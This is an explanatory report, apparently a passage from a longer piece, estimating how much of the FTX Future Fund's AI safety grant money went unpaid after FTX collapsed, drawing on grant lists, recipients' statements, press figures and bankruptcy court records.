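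This is still a guess, because the $6.5 million could be the sum of several smaller grants, and some of it could have come from another part of FTX. If the guess is right, at least $1.5 million reached the centre in some other way, perhaps through regrants or a later staff-led grant, and the centre received more than any other AI safety group known to have received money from the fund.

### Organisations, academics and individuals

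On 27 July 2022, the fund's public lists contained 46 regrants worth about $14.5 million and 66 other grants and investments worth about $76.8 million. The total of about $91 million was well below the $132 million the staff had reported a month earlier. Each entry had a recipient, an amount and a short description, but no subject category.

Going by the descriptions, 31 of these 112 entries were mainly about making advanced AI safe. They include technical research, work on AI policy and forecasting, and training for people who wanted to enter the field. They add up to $12.2 million:

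| Recipient | Regrants | Other grants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations and training programmes | 7 ($6,367,000) | 2 ($490,000) | 9 ($6,857,000) |
| University researchers | 1 ($380,000) | 6 ($3,660,000) | 7 ($4,040,000) |
| Other individuals | 7 ($267,600) | 2 ($400,000) | 9 ($667,600) |
| Competitions | 5 ($525,000) | 1 ($100,000) | 6 ($625,000) |
| All | 20 ($7,539,600) | 11 ($4,650,000) | 31 ($12,189,600) |

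A few of these placements are debatable. For example, an individual might have used a grant to hire other people, and a small organisation might have been only one person. Moving such entries between rows would noticeably change the small rows but barely affect the large ones.

Ought accounts for 41% of the named AI safety money. Its AI research assistant, Elicit, was partly a test of whether people could supervise AI systems by checking each step of their reasoning rather than only the final answer. The next largest grant was $1.5 million to Cornell University, where the mathematician Lionel Levine planned to work with students and collaborators on the theory of alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. The next two grants were for researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Anca Dragan was to receive $800,000 for work on how AI systems could learn human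 values that still apply in new situations, and Sergey Levine was to receive $600,000 for a study of deception and persuasion by language models.

Most grants to individuals were far smaller. Thomas Kwa's was $37,500 for three months of AI safety research, Andi Peng's was $42,600 for four months of salary and computing, and Aaron Scher's was $28,500 for a summer of alignment research in Berkeley. Eight of the 31 entries were under $50,000 and together totaled $287,600, less than 6% of Ought's grant.

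The academic grants were larger, and some ran for longer. Claudia Shi, a doctoral student at Columbia University, was to receive $100,000 over three years for research assistants. According to ABI, at least 20 researchers at top universities had grants of more than $100,000 from the fund. The total of just over $13 million for university-linked projects covers all subjects, and the seven AI safety grants in the table make up about $4 million of it. Much of the rest was for biosecurity and economics, including $1.55 million for a Boston University laboratory developing antibody treatments.

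Regrantors recommended most of the grants to individuals, but 84% of the money in their named AI safety grants was for organisations and training programmes because Ought's grant was so large. An estimate that treats regrants as small payments to independent researchers would therefore be badly wrong.

The money in the full June category was similarly concentrated. Ought, the unnamed recipient and Cornell account for $11.5 million, or about 58% of the $20 million. The other 73 grants totaled roughly $8.5 million, an average of about $116,000 each. The total shortfall therefore depended more on how much these three recipients were paid than on how much all the others were paid.

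### AI grants missing from the July lists

The named grants account for nearly all the open-call money. The 11 outside the regranting programme total $4.65 million, while the staff counted 15 open-call AI grants worth about $5 million. One of the missing four may be a $230,000 grant to Peter Hrosso to train language models to predict the answers to questions in a prediction market. The grant concerned AI, but its description does not mention safety.

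The gap is much larger for regrants. The staff had counted 60 AI regrants worth about $11 million by mid-June, but only 20 regrants in the July lists, worth $7.5 million, can be identified as AI safety. The lists therefore leave out about 40 regrants worth about $3.5 million.

Some of these were the small summer grants to students, which are nearly all missing from the July lists. But even 25 of those grants at the $20,000 maximum would total only $500,000. The other missing regrants must have averaged well over $100,000, unless the staff's AI category included projects with little connection to safety.

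The July lists were incomplete in other subjects too. They omit a $200,000 regrant to the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which builds software for making estimates, even though the staff had used that regrant as an example in June. The staff must have added many entries over the following months, because Abramovitch's total of $132.7 million came from later copies. Most of those additions may have been older grants that the June total already included.

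### McAleese's estimate of $32 million

In a survey of AI safety funding posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stephen McAleese estimated that the Future Fund gave the field about $32 million between February and August 2022. McAleese worked from the fund's grants database and counted about $20 million up to June, the same as in the staff's AI category.

McAleese defined AI safety as research on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction. That definition excludes work on unemployment, fairness, privacy and disinformation. McAleese's examples of Future Fund grants include Ought, Cornell, a survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, and $30,000 in prizes for papers on making computer vision systems harder to fool. All four are among the 31 entries counted above.

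McAleese's estimate excludes grants made after 1 August because recipients might have had to return money they received within about 90 days of the bankruptcy. That makes sense for a survey of how much money the field had to spend, but the cut-off is unsuitable for estimating unpaid commitments because it removes the grants most likely to have been unpaid when FTX collapsed.

McAleese also warned that $32 million would be too high if the fund had not paid many of the grants. The figure is therefore an estimate of what the fund committed, although McAleese described the money as donated.

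The increase from $20 million to $32 million is surprisingly fast. The fund had committed about $5 million a month to AI between its launch and the end of June. To reach $32 million by 1 August, it would have needed to commit $12 million in July. It may have done so, since the staff had about $25 million in grants of all kinds nearly ready in June. But the later total may also include projects that the staff had filed under other subjects, or older grants that they had not yet classified. McAleese did not publish a list of the grants behind the increase with the estimate.

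### The New York Times figure of $30 million

The New York Times reached a similar total. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a December 2022 article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, drew on the newspaper's reporting and reported that the Future Fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety. "Earmarked" could cover both money promised to named recipients and money set aside for the subject, so it does not show that the fund had paid the $30 million.

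The same article reports $6 million for work on the safety of large language models, including their production of misinformation. This probably overlaps with the grants already described, so adding it to the $30 million would probably count Ought's grant twice. The July lists contain five AI safety projects on language models, worth about $6.3 million in all, and Ought's grant makes up $5 million of that. The other four include Sergey Levine's study of deception and a contest with $250,000 in prizes for finding tasks on which larger models do worse.

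*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* also mentions a $1.25 million grant to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems from acting against human interests. The centre is not on the July lists. If the grant was a regrant from before mid-June, it would account for about a third of the $3.5 million gap in AI regrants. If the fund made the grant later, it would help explain why McAleese's total is higher than the staff's.

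The Times figure and McAleese's differ by only $2 million. Their agreement is weaker evidence than a match between two separate sets of payment records would be, because the reporters and McAleese both had access to the fund's public lists and may have counted many of the same entries.

A rough check is possible without classifying individual grants. In June, AI made up about 35% of the regranted money and 10% of the rest. If those shares had stayed the same, ChainCatcher's totals for 1 September would give:

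AI commitments = (35% × $50 million) + (10% × $160 million) ≈ $34 million

If the $160 million already included regrants, AI's overall June share of 15% would give $24 million. That is a good deal lower than the first result, which is close to both McAleese's estimate and the Times figure. The 10% share is the least reliable input, because half of it comes from the single unnamed grant. One more staff-led grant of that size over the summer would have added $5 million to the total, but the staff might just as easily have made none.

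### Projects only partly about AI

These totals depend on what counts as AI safety. *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022) distinguishes AI safety, which usually means preventing a future AI from destroying humanity, from AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as racist software. Kahn thought the division unhelpful because both fields try to make AI systems do what people want and avoid what they don't. Someone who agreed might count more of the fund's grants as AI safety.

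The choice of definition matters for grants like the $500,000 for Public Editor, a project that combined human feedback with machine learning to label misinformation and faulty reasoning in news articles. The project used AI to address a present-day problem, so it doesn't meet McAleese's definition and isn't among the 31 entries. A broader definition that covered misinformation might include it.

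Five other projects in the July lists combined AI safety with something else, or worked on AI without an explicit safety purpose:

- $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists for work on immigration and AI policy;
- $320,000 to the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, which wanted to bring academics into AI safety and also worked on biological risks;
- $230,000 to Hrosso for the prediction-market project;
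- $190,000 to James Lin for student journalists to write about AI safety, alternatives to meat, and biosecurity;
- $135,000 to EffiSciences, a French group that encouraged students and academics to work on AI safety, pandemics and climate change.

Together these grants come to about $1.9 million. The staff may already have put some of them in the AI category. For instance, a grant for immigration and AI policy could reasonably go under either AI or economic growth.

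Two intermediaries make a larger difference. The Future Fund committed $3.9 million to the Long-Term Future Fund, a separate grantmaker that supports individuals and small groups, often with grants of around $25,000. McAleese estimates that about half of the money the Long-Term Future Fund had given out since 2017 went to AI safety. At that rate, about $2 million of the commitment would have gone to AI safety, but nobody could have known the exact share in advance because the Long-Term Future Fund chose its recipients later.

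Lightcone's $2 million is harder to divide. Lightcone ran LessWrong, where many alignment researchers publish and discuss their work, but it also organised conferences and maintained an office for effective altruist organisations. Both AI and biosecurity researchers worked in that office. Counting the whole $2 million as AI safety funding would overstate the total, but leaving it out would omit money that supported the field.

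### Narrow and broad counts

A narrow count includes only the projects that the fund's staff had classed as AI by the end of June, which total $20 million. The staff knew the projects, including unpublished ones, and classified them before anyone had a reason to estimate losses. If the category included general AI work, the figure slightly overstates AI safety commitments up to that date. It also omits everything the fund approved from July onwards, so it is too low as a measure of all AI safety commitments.

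A broad count starts from McAleese's $32 million and adds the intermediaries and the mixed projects in full:

| Component | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The staff's AI category at the end of June | $20.0M | $20.0M |
| Increase to McAleese's total on 1 August | $12.0M | $32.0M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3.9M | $35.9M |
| Lightcone | $2.0M | $37.9M |
| Five mixed projects | $1.9M | $39.8M |

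The resulting $40 million probably overstates AI safety commitments up to the beginning of August. McAleese may have already included some of the grants in the last three rows, and parts of those grants were for other causes. If McAleese included all of them, the broad count would be $32 million.

Later grants could raise the total, since neither count includes anything the fund approved between August and November. The broad count also leaves out Longview's $15 million and the Centre for Effective Altruism's $14 million, because the grant descriptions do not mention AI. Some of that money could have supported AI safety through Longview's own grants or through student groups that encouraged members to enter the field. If 15% of it went to AI, the same share as in the whole fund, the broad count would rise by about $4 million.

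Most of the difference between the two counts comes from the periods they cover and the uncertain $12 million increase. The intermediaries and mixed projects add less than $8 million. Knowing when the fund approved each AI grant would therefore narrow the range more than agreeing on a definition of AI safety.

### The $530 million total and Anthropic

The Times also reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, according to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*. Anthropic, which builds language models and studies their safety, received $500 million of it. That leaves about $30 million, which matches the Future Fund's reported total for AI safety.

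The $500 million was an investment in Anthropic's Series B, a round in which investors buy shares in a growing company. Anthropic announced that Bankman-Fried had led the round. Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also took part. Anthropic, which then had about 40 employees, said it would use its growth to develop safe AI systems, so journalists understandably included the investment among FTX's contributions to the field.

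But Anthropic had already received the money in exchange for shares, so it was not waiting for a grant instalment when FTX collapsed. The debtors could sell those shares to repay creditors, whereas a grant to a student would normally have left FTX with nothing to sell.

Kahn listed the $580 million raised in Anthropic's investment round separately from the $160 million the Future Fund had pledged. The $580 million covers all investors in the round, so FTX's own stake was smaller. Kahn also wrote that the pledges included "a lot of research into A.I. Safety", citing prizes at machine learning conferences as an example. Prizes were a small part of the AI money. The grant for the Trojan Detection Challenge, which matches Kahn's description, was a hundredth the size of Ought's grant.

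Starting from the $530 million would greatly exaggerate the shortfall. If half of it had gone unpaid, roughly the share that the press figures suggest for the Future Fund, the loss to AI would have been $265 million, which is more than the fund is known to have promised across all subjects.

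## What recipients said they received

Some recipients reported how much they received, which the grant lists do not show. Among AI safety groups, the Alignment Research Center received its whole grant and Lightcone received about $4 million, but the payments to Ought and Cornell are unknown. The largest unpaid grant with a known recipient was almost $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

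### AI safety groups

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received $1.25 million earlier in 2022 and still had most of it after the collapse, according to ARC's *Funding from FTX*. Its staff decided the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, so they set it aside. In 2024 they returned it to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative costs. None of ARC's grant therefore counts as unpaid.

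In their June update, the fund's staff reported a $2 million grant to Lightcone, but Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, later put its grants from FTX at around $4 million. Lightcone had spent almost all of this by the time FTX failed, mostly on its offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for technical research.

Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* describes court filings that give a similar total. FTX sent $2 million in March 2022 to the Center for Applied Rationality, the non-profit that Lightcone was legally part of, and another $2.9 million in 14 wire transfers by October. According to Habryka, the estate's claim included a $1 million deposit for a hotel purchase, which went to a title company and never belonged to Lightcone. Subtracting the deposit reduces the total from $4.9 million to $3.9 million. Protos described the deposit as separate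 from the $4.9 million, but Habryka's version is more likely because it makes the two accounts agree.

The March payment was probably the $2 million grant in the June update. A forum user who had read the estate's complaint dated the first transfer to 3 March, three days after the Future Fund opened. The fund therefore seems to have paid this grant in full almost immediately.

It is less clear how much Lightcone received of another $1.5 million that FTX approved in October. The remaining $1.9 million in grant payments could include all of it. But the same forum user dated the last transfer to 3 October, so any instalment due after that never arrived. FTX could have left anywhere from zero to $1.5 million of its commitment to Lightcone unpaid.

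After settlement proceedings, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university researchers working on risks to humanity's survival, returned all the money it had received from FTX. Its forum announcement does not include the amount.

It is unknown how much Ought and Cornell received of the two largest AI safety grants in the July lists, $5 million and $1.5 million respectively. Cornell did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023). It is also unknown how much AI Impacts received of the grant of up to $250,000 that the fund had promised for its survey. The three grants total up to $6.75 million, about a third of the $20 million in the staff's AI category. Figures for the Center for AI Safety come from the debtors' court filings.

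The fund had approved Ought's grant by mid-June, almost five months before FTX collapsed, so it may well have paid at least a first instalment. But the Centre for Effective Altruism's grant was about as old and was still unpaid in November.

### The Centre for Effective Altruism's missing $14 million

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) never received almost $14 million that the fund had promised, according to Bloomberg News. That grant is about 15% of the $90 million that Bloomberg's anonymous source said had gone unpaid.

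CEA's parent organisation at the time, Effective Ventures, later repaid money to the FTX estate, which seems at first to contradict this. Effective Ventures was a pair of charities, one in Britain and one in the United States. Its *EV updates* gives the repayment as $26,786,503, equal to everything the two charities had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. *Habryka's quick takes* puts the American charity's part at $22.5 million. A forum user who had read the court papers replied that most of this had been for CEA and Longview Philanthropy, so CEA had received some FTX money that year.

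Both accounts can be true. The forum user listed $2.5 million for the Atlas Fellowship and about $750,000 each for the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. That leaves about $18.5 million for CEA and Longview. If Longview received the full $15 million the fund had promised, CEA received about $3.5 million. CEA's money may have come from an earlier grant or another part of the FTX Foundation, while the grant of almost $14 million remained unpaid.

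These figures also allow a check that does not rely on Bloomberg. The fund had promised CEA and Longview a combined total of about $28.9 million. Even if they also received all $4.2 million that went to the British charity, they would have received $22.8 million, leaving about $6 million unpaid. This assumes they received no grant money except through Effective Ventures, which may be wrong for Longview.

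The Long-Term Future Fund is the most important item in the breakdown for AI safety. The Future Fund had promised it $3.9 million, of which about $750,000 arrived through the American charity. The other $3.15 million may have come through the British one, or may never have arrived. Since the Long-Term Future Fund spent about half its money on AI safety, this grant could account for up to $1.6 million of the field's shortfall.

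### Students, researchers and small organisations

Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science at the University of Cambridge, lost his entire $158,000 grant. He told Howcroft that he began his studies in October 2022 and expected the money in time for his first end-of-term bill. His fees were about £27,000 a year and his stipend was £18,000, so the grant would have covered a little under three years at the exchange rate in Howcroft's article. His college gave him until 31 January 2023 to find other funding. He found none, put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February.

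The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on science and innovation policy, also never received its grant, and neither did a Harvard undergraduate.

Other small recipients received their money before the collapse. 1Day Sooner had received both of its grants, totalling $375,000. In August, the fund awarded $30,000 to the Topos Institute, a mathematical research organisation, for a retreat in January 2023. According to its *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022), the money had already arrived, and the institute was returning all of it. The fund had therefore paid this regrant within about three months, while CEA was still waiting for a much larger grant from before July. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, a blogger called Elizabeth described receiving two grants in summer 2022, totalling $33,000.

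An American grantee who had received more than $150,000 told Howcroft that hundreds of university students had probably received $10,000 to $50,000 each. The grantee, who asked to remain anonymous, based this estimate on the numbers in online groups and forums. The estimate seems too high for the fund's direct grants, since the staff had counted only 119 grants under $50,000 by the end of June, and not all of those were for students. The number of grants may have grown over the summer, or the grantee may have included students who received FTX money through an intermediary such as the Atlas Fellowship.

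Lost student grants can't explain most of the reported $90 million. Subtracting CEA's grant leaves about $76 million, equal to 480 grants the size of Kettnaker's. The fund's grants below $500,000 totaled $22 million by the end of June. If Bloomberg's source was right, at least $54 million of the shortfall must have come from other large grants or from grants approved after June.

### Payments by recipient

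This table lists the AI safety recipients first, including the Long-Term Future Fund and BERI, although both also supported other work. Money that a recipient later returned still counts as paid.

| Recipient | Promised | Paid | Unpaid | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI safety** | | | | |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25M | $1.25M | $0 | ARC |
| Lightcone | At least $3.9M | About $3.9M | $0 to $1.5M | Habryka; Protos |
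| Ought | $5M | Unknown | Unknown | Fund's public list |
| Cornell University | $1.5M | Unknown | Unknown | Fund's public list |
| AI Impacts | Up to $250,000 | Unknown | Unknown | Fund's public list |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3.9M | At least $0.75M | $0 to $3.15M | Fund's public list; reply to Habryka |
| BERI | Unknown | Some, amount unknown | Unknown | BERI |
| **Other recipients** | | | | |
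| Centre for Effective Altruism | $13.9M | $0 of this grant | $13.9M | Bloomberg News; Kahn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $15M | Unknown | Unknown | Fund's June update |
| Atlas Fellowship | $5M | At least $2.5M | $0 to $2.5M | Fund's June update; reply to Habryka |
| Institute for Progress | Unknown | $0 | Whole grant | Bloomberg News |
| Korbinian Kettnaker | $158,000 | $0 | $158,000 | Howcroft |
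| Harvard undergraduate | Unknown | $0 | Whole grant | Bloomberg News |
| 1Day Sooner | $375,000 | $375,000 | $0 | Bloomberg News |
| Topos Institute | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 | Topos Institute |
| Elizabeth, a blogger | $33,000 | $33,000 | None reported | *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* |

No AI safety group in the table has a confirmed unpaid amount, so the unpaid total for these groups could be zero. But it is not known how much Ought received, and its unpaid amount alone could be $5 million.

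In the clearest cases, the recipient had received either the whole grant or none of it. Kettnaker had not received even a first instalment of a grant for several years of study. If the fund treated most AI grants the same way, the unpaid part of Ought's grant would be either zero or $5 million, and an estimate of half would be wrong.

The Future Fund may still have paid some grants in instalments, particularly to larger organisations, as Building a Stronger Future did with its grant to ProPublica (2022). The figures for the Atlas Fellowship would fit either a half-paid grant or one that arrived partly through the British charity.

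### Declined grants and hopes of more money

The grants that Our World in Data and MITRE declined totalled almost $8 million. Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, told Kahn that the organisation had applied for its grant but that its board of trustees rejected the fund's offer. Kahn's article had initially included the grant among the fund's pledges, and Fortune updated the article twice that week to add and clarify Roser's account.

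These two entries make up about 5% of the $160 million the fund reported for 1 September. Anyone who compared the list with the payments would find no money to either organisation and could easily count the full $8 million as unpaid. Neither grant was for AI safety, so removing them lowers the fund's total commitments but not the AI total.

The Topos Institute also described its grant as "declined", but it had already received the money. Its $30,000 therefore belongs with returned money.

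Some organisations had hoped for much larger sums than the fund had promised. Goodly Labs, the non-profit behind the Public Editor project, had heard that it might get up to $30 million in 2023. That maximum would have been sixty times the $500,000 listed for Public Editor and a third of the reported $90 million shortfall. Losing that prospect could have upset the organisation's plans, but the fund had not committed to the money.

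### Why many recipients said little

Grantees who had received money had legal reasons to keep quiet. In 2023 Habryka left some of the estate's messages unanswered while he spent months choosing a lawyer. The bankruptcy lawyers he interviewed advised him to wait, partly because the estate could use anything he told it against him. He later thought following this advice was a mistake. When another forum user asked about settlement offers, Habryka said he probably couldn't answer without risking legal privilege, the protection for confidential talks with lawyers.

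Mark Felger, a lawyer at the American firm Cozen O'Connor, told Howcroft that about a dozen grantees had contacted him. Each had received between $100,000 and $2 million, so the total was somewhere between $1.2 million and $24 million. None had received a formal demand for repayment, and many planned to wait to see what happened in the bankruptcy case. Felger didn't identify them, so some may already be in the table.

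Several of the organisations that published statements were returning their grants. ARC called its decision straightforward because it had spent little of the money and other supporters were happy to replace the funding. It thought the decision was harder for groups that had already spent their grants and had poorer fundraising prospects. Those groups also had more to fear from publishing what they had received. The estate had nothing to reclaim from grantees who had never been paid, which may be why reporters could find people like Kettnaker who were willing to talk.

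Recipients' accounts are the best evidence on individual payments, because a grantee can usually tell whether the money arrived. But too few recipients have spoken for their accounts to give a reliable estimate of the unpaid share for the whole fund. Among the six whose amounts and outcomes are fairly clear, about 89% of the money went unpaid, or about 9% if CEA is excluded.

### Applications for replacement funding

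Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for replacement funding on 16 November 2022, five days after the bankruptcy filing. The invitation, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* (Stern 2022), was for people working on AI risk or biosecurity, or building the community concerned with the long-term future. They could apply if they had not received some or all of their promised money, wanted to return money they had received, or had their funding affected by the collapse in another way.

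The call shows that Open Philanthropy expected some grantees to have received only part of their money, but it gives no estimate of the total unpaid. Even a complete total of the amounts requested would not equal the unpaid commitments, because it would include requests to replace money that people planned to return and leave out money owed to grantees who found another funder or did not apply.

The amount that Open Philanthropy eventually granted would be an even poorer measure of what went unpaid. Stern warned that Open Philanthropy would judge applications by roughly its usual standard, which it expected to raise, and might reject a sizeable fraction of them. An AI safety researcher could therefore have lost a whole Future Fund grant and received no replacement.

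## What the bankruptcy records show

The court records mainly document payments. The debtors' lawyers wanted to recover money FTX had paid out, so they traced transfers to charities and had little reason to count promises FTX never kept. They documented at least $6.5 million in payments to the Center for AI Safety, which the fund's public lists omit, but published no total for the Future Fund.

### The examiner's count of donations

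In March 2024 the bankruptcy court appointed Robert Cleary as an independent examiner to summarise the debtors' investigations and recommend any further ones. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024) gives the broadest figures available for FTX's charitable payments. The debtors' law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, showed him a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations. It and a smaller firm had contacted over 300 non-profits that together received over $200 million. The debtors had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court.

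The non-profits the lawyers contacted had received an average of about $670,000 each, while those that repaid returned an average of about $1.4 million. The lawyers pursued the largest donations first and decided that the smallest would cost more to recover than they were worth. The court records are therefore most informative about large grants, which made up most of the Future Fund's money.

The $200 million covers donations from the whole FTX Group. The FTX Foundation was only one of the donors, and the Future Fund was only part of the foundation. For example, the debtors alleged that Bankman-Fried's father, a Stanford law professor, had directed more than $5.5 million of FTX money to Stanford. They also alleged that the foundation and a Bahamian company called Latona had taken more than $71 million to invest in and donate to life sciences companies. Latona called itself a non-profit,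 so some of that money may also be in the $200 million.

The figure is too narrow in other ways, because it covers only non-profits that the lawyers contacted and so leaves out the fund's grants to individuals and its investments in companies. The press figures imply that the Future Fund paid between $70 million and $120 million. That range is consistent with a total of over $200 million for the group, but so are many other amounts.

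The list of 1,200 donations would be far more useful. Cleary did not reproduce it, but cited it as a spreadsheet of charitable contribution "transfers", which suggests that each row records a payment. Anyone who had the list could compare what the Future Fund's grantees received with what the fund had promised them. Sullivan & Cromwell also interviewed Beckstead, the fund's former chief executive, on 27 February 2024, but Cleary gave no total for the fund from that interview.

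Another possible source is the statement of financial affairs that each bankrupt company must file. On the standard American form, the company lists its gifts and charitable contributions from the previous two years, except those to recipients who got less than $1,000 in total. Someone could in principle combine the statements from all 130-odd FTX companies, but nobody seems to have published such a count for the Future Fund.

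Even a complete count from those forms would probably leave out some payments to grantees. The debtors sued the FTX Foundation in at least two cases, which suggests that it was outside the bankruptcy. If a bankrupt company paid a grantee through the foundation, the company's form might list only the foundation.

### The payment trail

FTX had publicly committed at least 1% of its fee revenue to the foundation. In practice, the foundation's grants depended on transfers from various bank accounts, according to the debtors' second interim report, which Cleary quotes. Several of those accounts mixed customers' money with the companies' own.

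Some grants never passed through the foundation's accounts. On 19 May 2022, the foundation authorised a $300,000 grant to someone writing a book about how to work out humans' "utility function", a mathematical description of what they want. The money came directly from an account of North Dimension, the FTX affiliate that also paid 1Day Sooner. On 30 June, the same account supplied $400,000 for a group that made animated videos about effective altruism and related ideas.

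The second interim report describes both transfers as funding the grants and mentions no later instalments. They may therefore be two more cases of FTX paying in full up front. But the debtors chose the transfers as examples of how customers' money had left the company, so they do not show how often promised grants went unpaid.

Digital Money Box's *FTX Bankruptcy Team Releases Second Investigative Report; $7B Recovered* quotes John Ray, who ran the debtors, as saying it was "extremely challenging" to trace substantial assets to a particular source, or to separate FTX's operating funds from customers' deposits. This makes it hard to tell whose money FTX gave away, but counting what a charity received doesn't require knowing whether the money had belonged to customers.

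The number of accounts was a bigger obstacle to counting grants, because someone had to decide which payments in several companies' bank records were grants. Cleary wrote that the debtors' lawyers negotiated with recipients partly to establish that the money had come from FTX.

The legal recipient of a payment could also differ from the organization named on the fund's list, so a list of payments by legal recipient may not show whom the money was for. FTX sent Lightcone's money to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and directed all its communications there. Effective Ventures received money for the Centre for Effective Altruism, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund.

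Lightcone's $1 million hotel deposit shows how hard the money could be to trace. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy. The title company was then supposed to return the deposit to North Dimension but could not reach anyone there. After the debtors sued, Habryka wrote that the title company still had the money.

### The Center for AI Safety

The debtors' largest known inquiry into an AI safety group was about the Center for AI Safety. FTX paid it $6.5 million between May and September 2022, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023). The debtors asked the centre to account for the money voluntarily, and it refused. A phone call on 22 August 2023 and emails in early October did not settle the matter. The centre did not reply to a formal request dated 10 October, so on 25 October the debtors asked the court for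 a subpoena.

They wanted information about the payments and any contracts, Bloomberg Law reported. A contract could have shown how much FTX had promised, which is needed to tell whether anything was still unpaid in November 2022.

Cleary wrote that the debtors' lawyers had gone as far as filing a motion to compel disclosure against only one organisation. He did not name it, but it was probably the centre. No ruling, repayment or lawsuit against the centre seems to have been reported since.

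The centre received $6,658,500 in contributions in 2022, according to tax return figures reproduced in Intellispect's *Center For Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc*. If $6.5 million of that came from FTX, the company supplied about 98% of the centre's donations in its first year. The centre was formed in April 2022, a month before the payments began. It spent about $817,000 that year and had $5.9 million in cash at the end of December, so unlike Lightcone it still had most of the money after FTX collapsed.

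The return also lists no pledges or grants receivable, which are promised funds the centre still expected to collect. The centre might have written off an unpaid FTX grant by the end of December, but the return shows no expense large enough to be a multimillion-dollar write-off. A grant that depended on a future condition might never have entered the accounts. The return therefore makes a large unpaid commitment to the centre less likely but doesn't rule it out.

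The Future Fund's public lists had no entry under the centre's name in late July, almost three months after the payments began. They included $50,000 for the Trojan Detection Challenge, which the centre hosted with academic institutions, but that is less than 1% of the $6.5 million. Anyone estimating payments from the lists would have missed almost all of the centre's money.

FTX had begun paying the centre by the time of the fund's June update, which makes it more likely that the centre was the unnamed recipient of the $5 million AI grant in that update. If so, the grant is already in the staff's $20 million AI category, and adding the full $6.5 million would count it twice. The fund would also have paid about a quarter of the money in that category to one organisation by September.

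Cause IQ, a database of non-profits, also lists a $5.16 million grant to the centre from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, but does not give the grant's purpose. It could have replaced money the centre expected to return, or could equally have been ordinary support.

### Which payments the estate could recover

The date 90 days before the bankruptcy, about 11 August 2022, matters for only one kind of clawback, but recipients of FTX grants often assumed that only payments after it were at risk.

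The 90-day rule covers preferences, which are payments that a company about to fail makes to one creditor at the expense of the others. A court can reverse such a payment so that the creditors share the loss more evenly. The rule applies to payments on existing debts, so a gift that FTX had no legal obligation to make might not count as a preference.

Fraudulent-transfer claims under section 548 of the American bankruptcy code cover a longer period, the two years before the bankruptcy filing, and state laws often allow more. Despite the name, they don't require the recipient to have been dishonest. The estate can win by proving either that the company made the payment with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors, or that it was insolvent and received too little in return. The second ground is a serious problem for a charity, since donors normally get nothing of financial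 value for their money.

For FTX, the two-year period began on 11 November 2020, well before the Future Fund opened, so every grant the fund paid fell within it. A payment made in March 2022 was safer than one made in September only because the estate had one fewer legal argument for recovering it.

The debtors pursued payments made before 11 August. Three of the six transfer dates in their complaint against Lightcone were earlier than that: 3 March, 8 July and 13 July. The inquiry into the Center for AI Safety also went back to May.

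The size of a grant probably mattered more than its date in practice, because a lawsuit over a small grant could cost more than it recovered. But Molly, a member of Open Philanthropy's legal team, wrote in the forum post *FTX Examiner Report* that many grantees had received clawback letters from the debtors for less than $50,000. She did not know what amount the lawyers considered too small to pursue.

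The Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998 protects some charitable gifts from clawbacks, but only gifts by individuals. Habryka thought that extending it to foundations and companies would be a substantial improvement. He also wrote that judges had called for more protection for charities after having to rule against them. A forum user objected that the change would not have helped Lightcone, because the law does not protect gifts made with intent to defraud creditors. The user also argued that the charity had at least been able to use the money for its work, while FTX's victims had received nothing from the donation.

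Early in 2024, the debtors told the court they expected to repay customers in full, which gave some grantees hope that the clawbacks would stop. But being able to repay customers in 2024 did not prove that FTX had been solvent when it made the grants. The debtors sued Lightcone a few months later.

### The Effective Ventures settlement

Effective Ventures returned $26.8 million, the largest known repayment by a group linked to AI safety. If the debtors counted that money in the $70 million they had collected by March 2024, it made up 38% of the total.

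The American charity had received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019 on top of its $22.5 million in 2022, according to a forum user who had read the court papers and replied to Habryka. Under the terms, the debtors gave up their claim to the older money in return for all of the 2022 money. The 2018 payments were made more than four years before FTX filed for bankruptcy, an important threshold in the applicable law, and it was less clear that Alameda had been insolvent that early.

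The forum user thought Effective Ventures had most likely concluded that it had no workable defence for 2022. Another possibility was that it could have done better in court but did not want the bad publicity. The debtors told the court that suing the many smaller groups and individuals who had received money through the American charity would not have been worth the cost, and that some of them might have had extra defences.

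A representative of Effective Ventures replied that none of its projects would have to contribute more money to the settlement, and that new donations would not pay for it. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost. The Long-Term Future Fund therefore did not have to give up its roughly $750,000, although the estate recovered an equal amount from Effective Ventures. The settlement does not directly affect the rest of the $3.9 million that the Future Fund had promised the Long-Term Future Fund.

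### Lightcone and the Center for Applied Rationality

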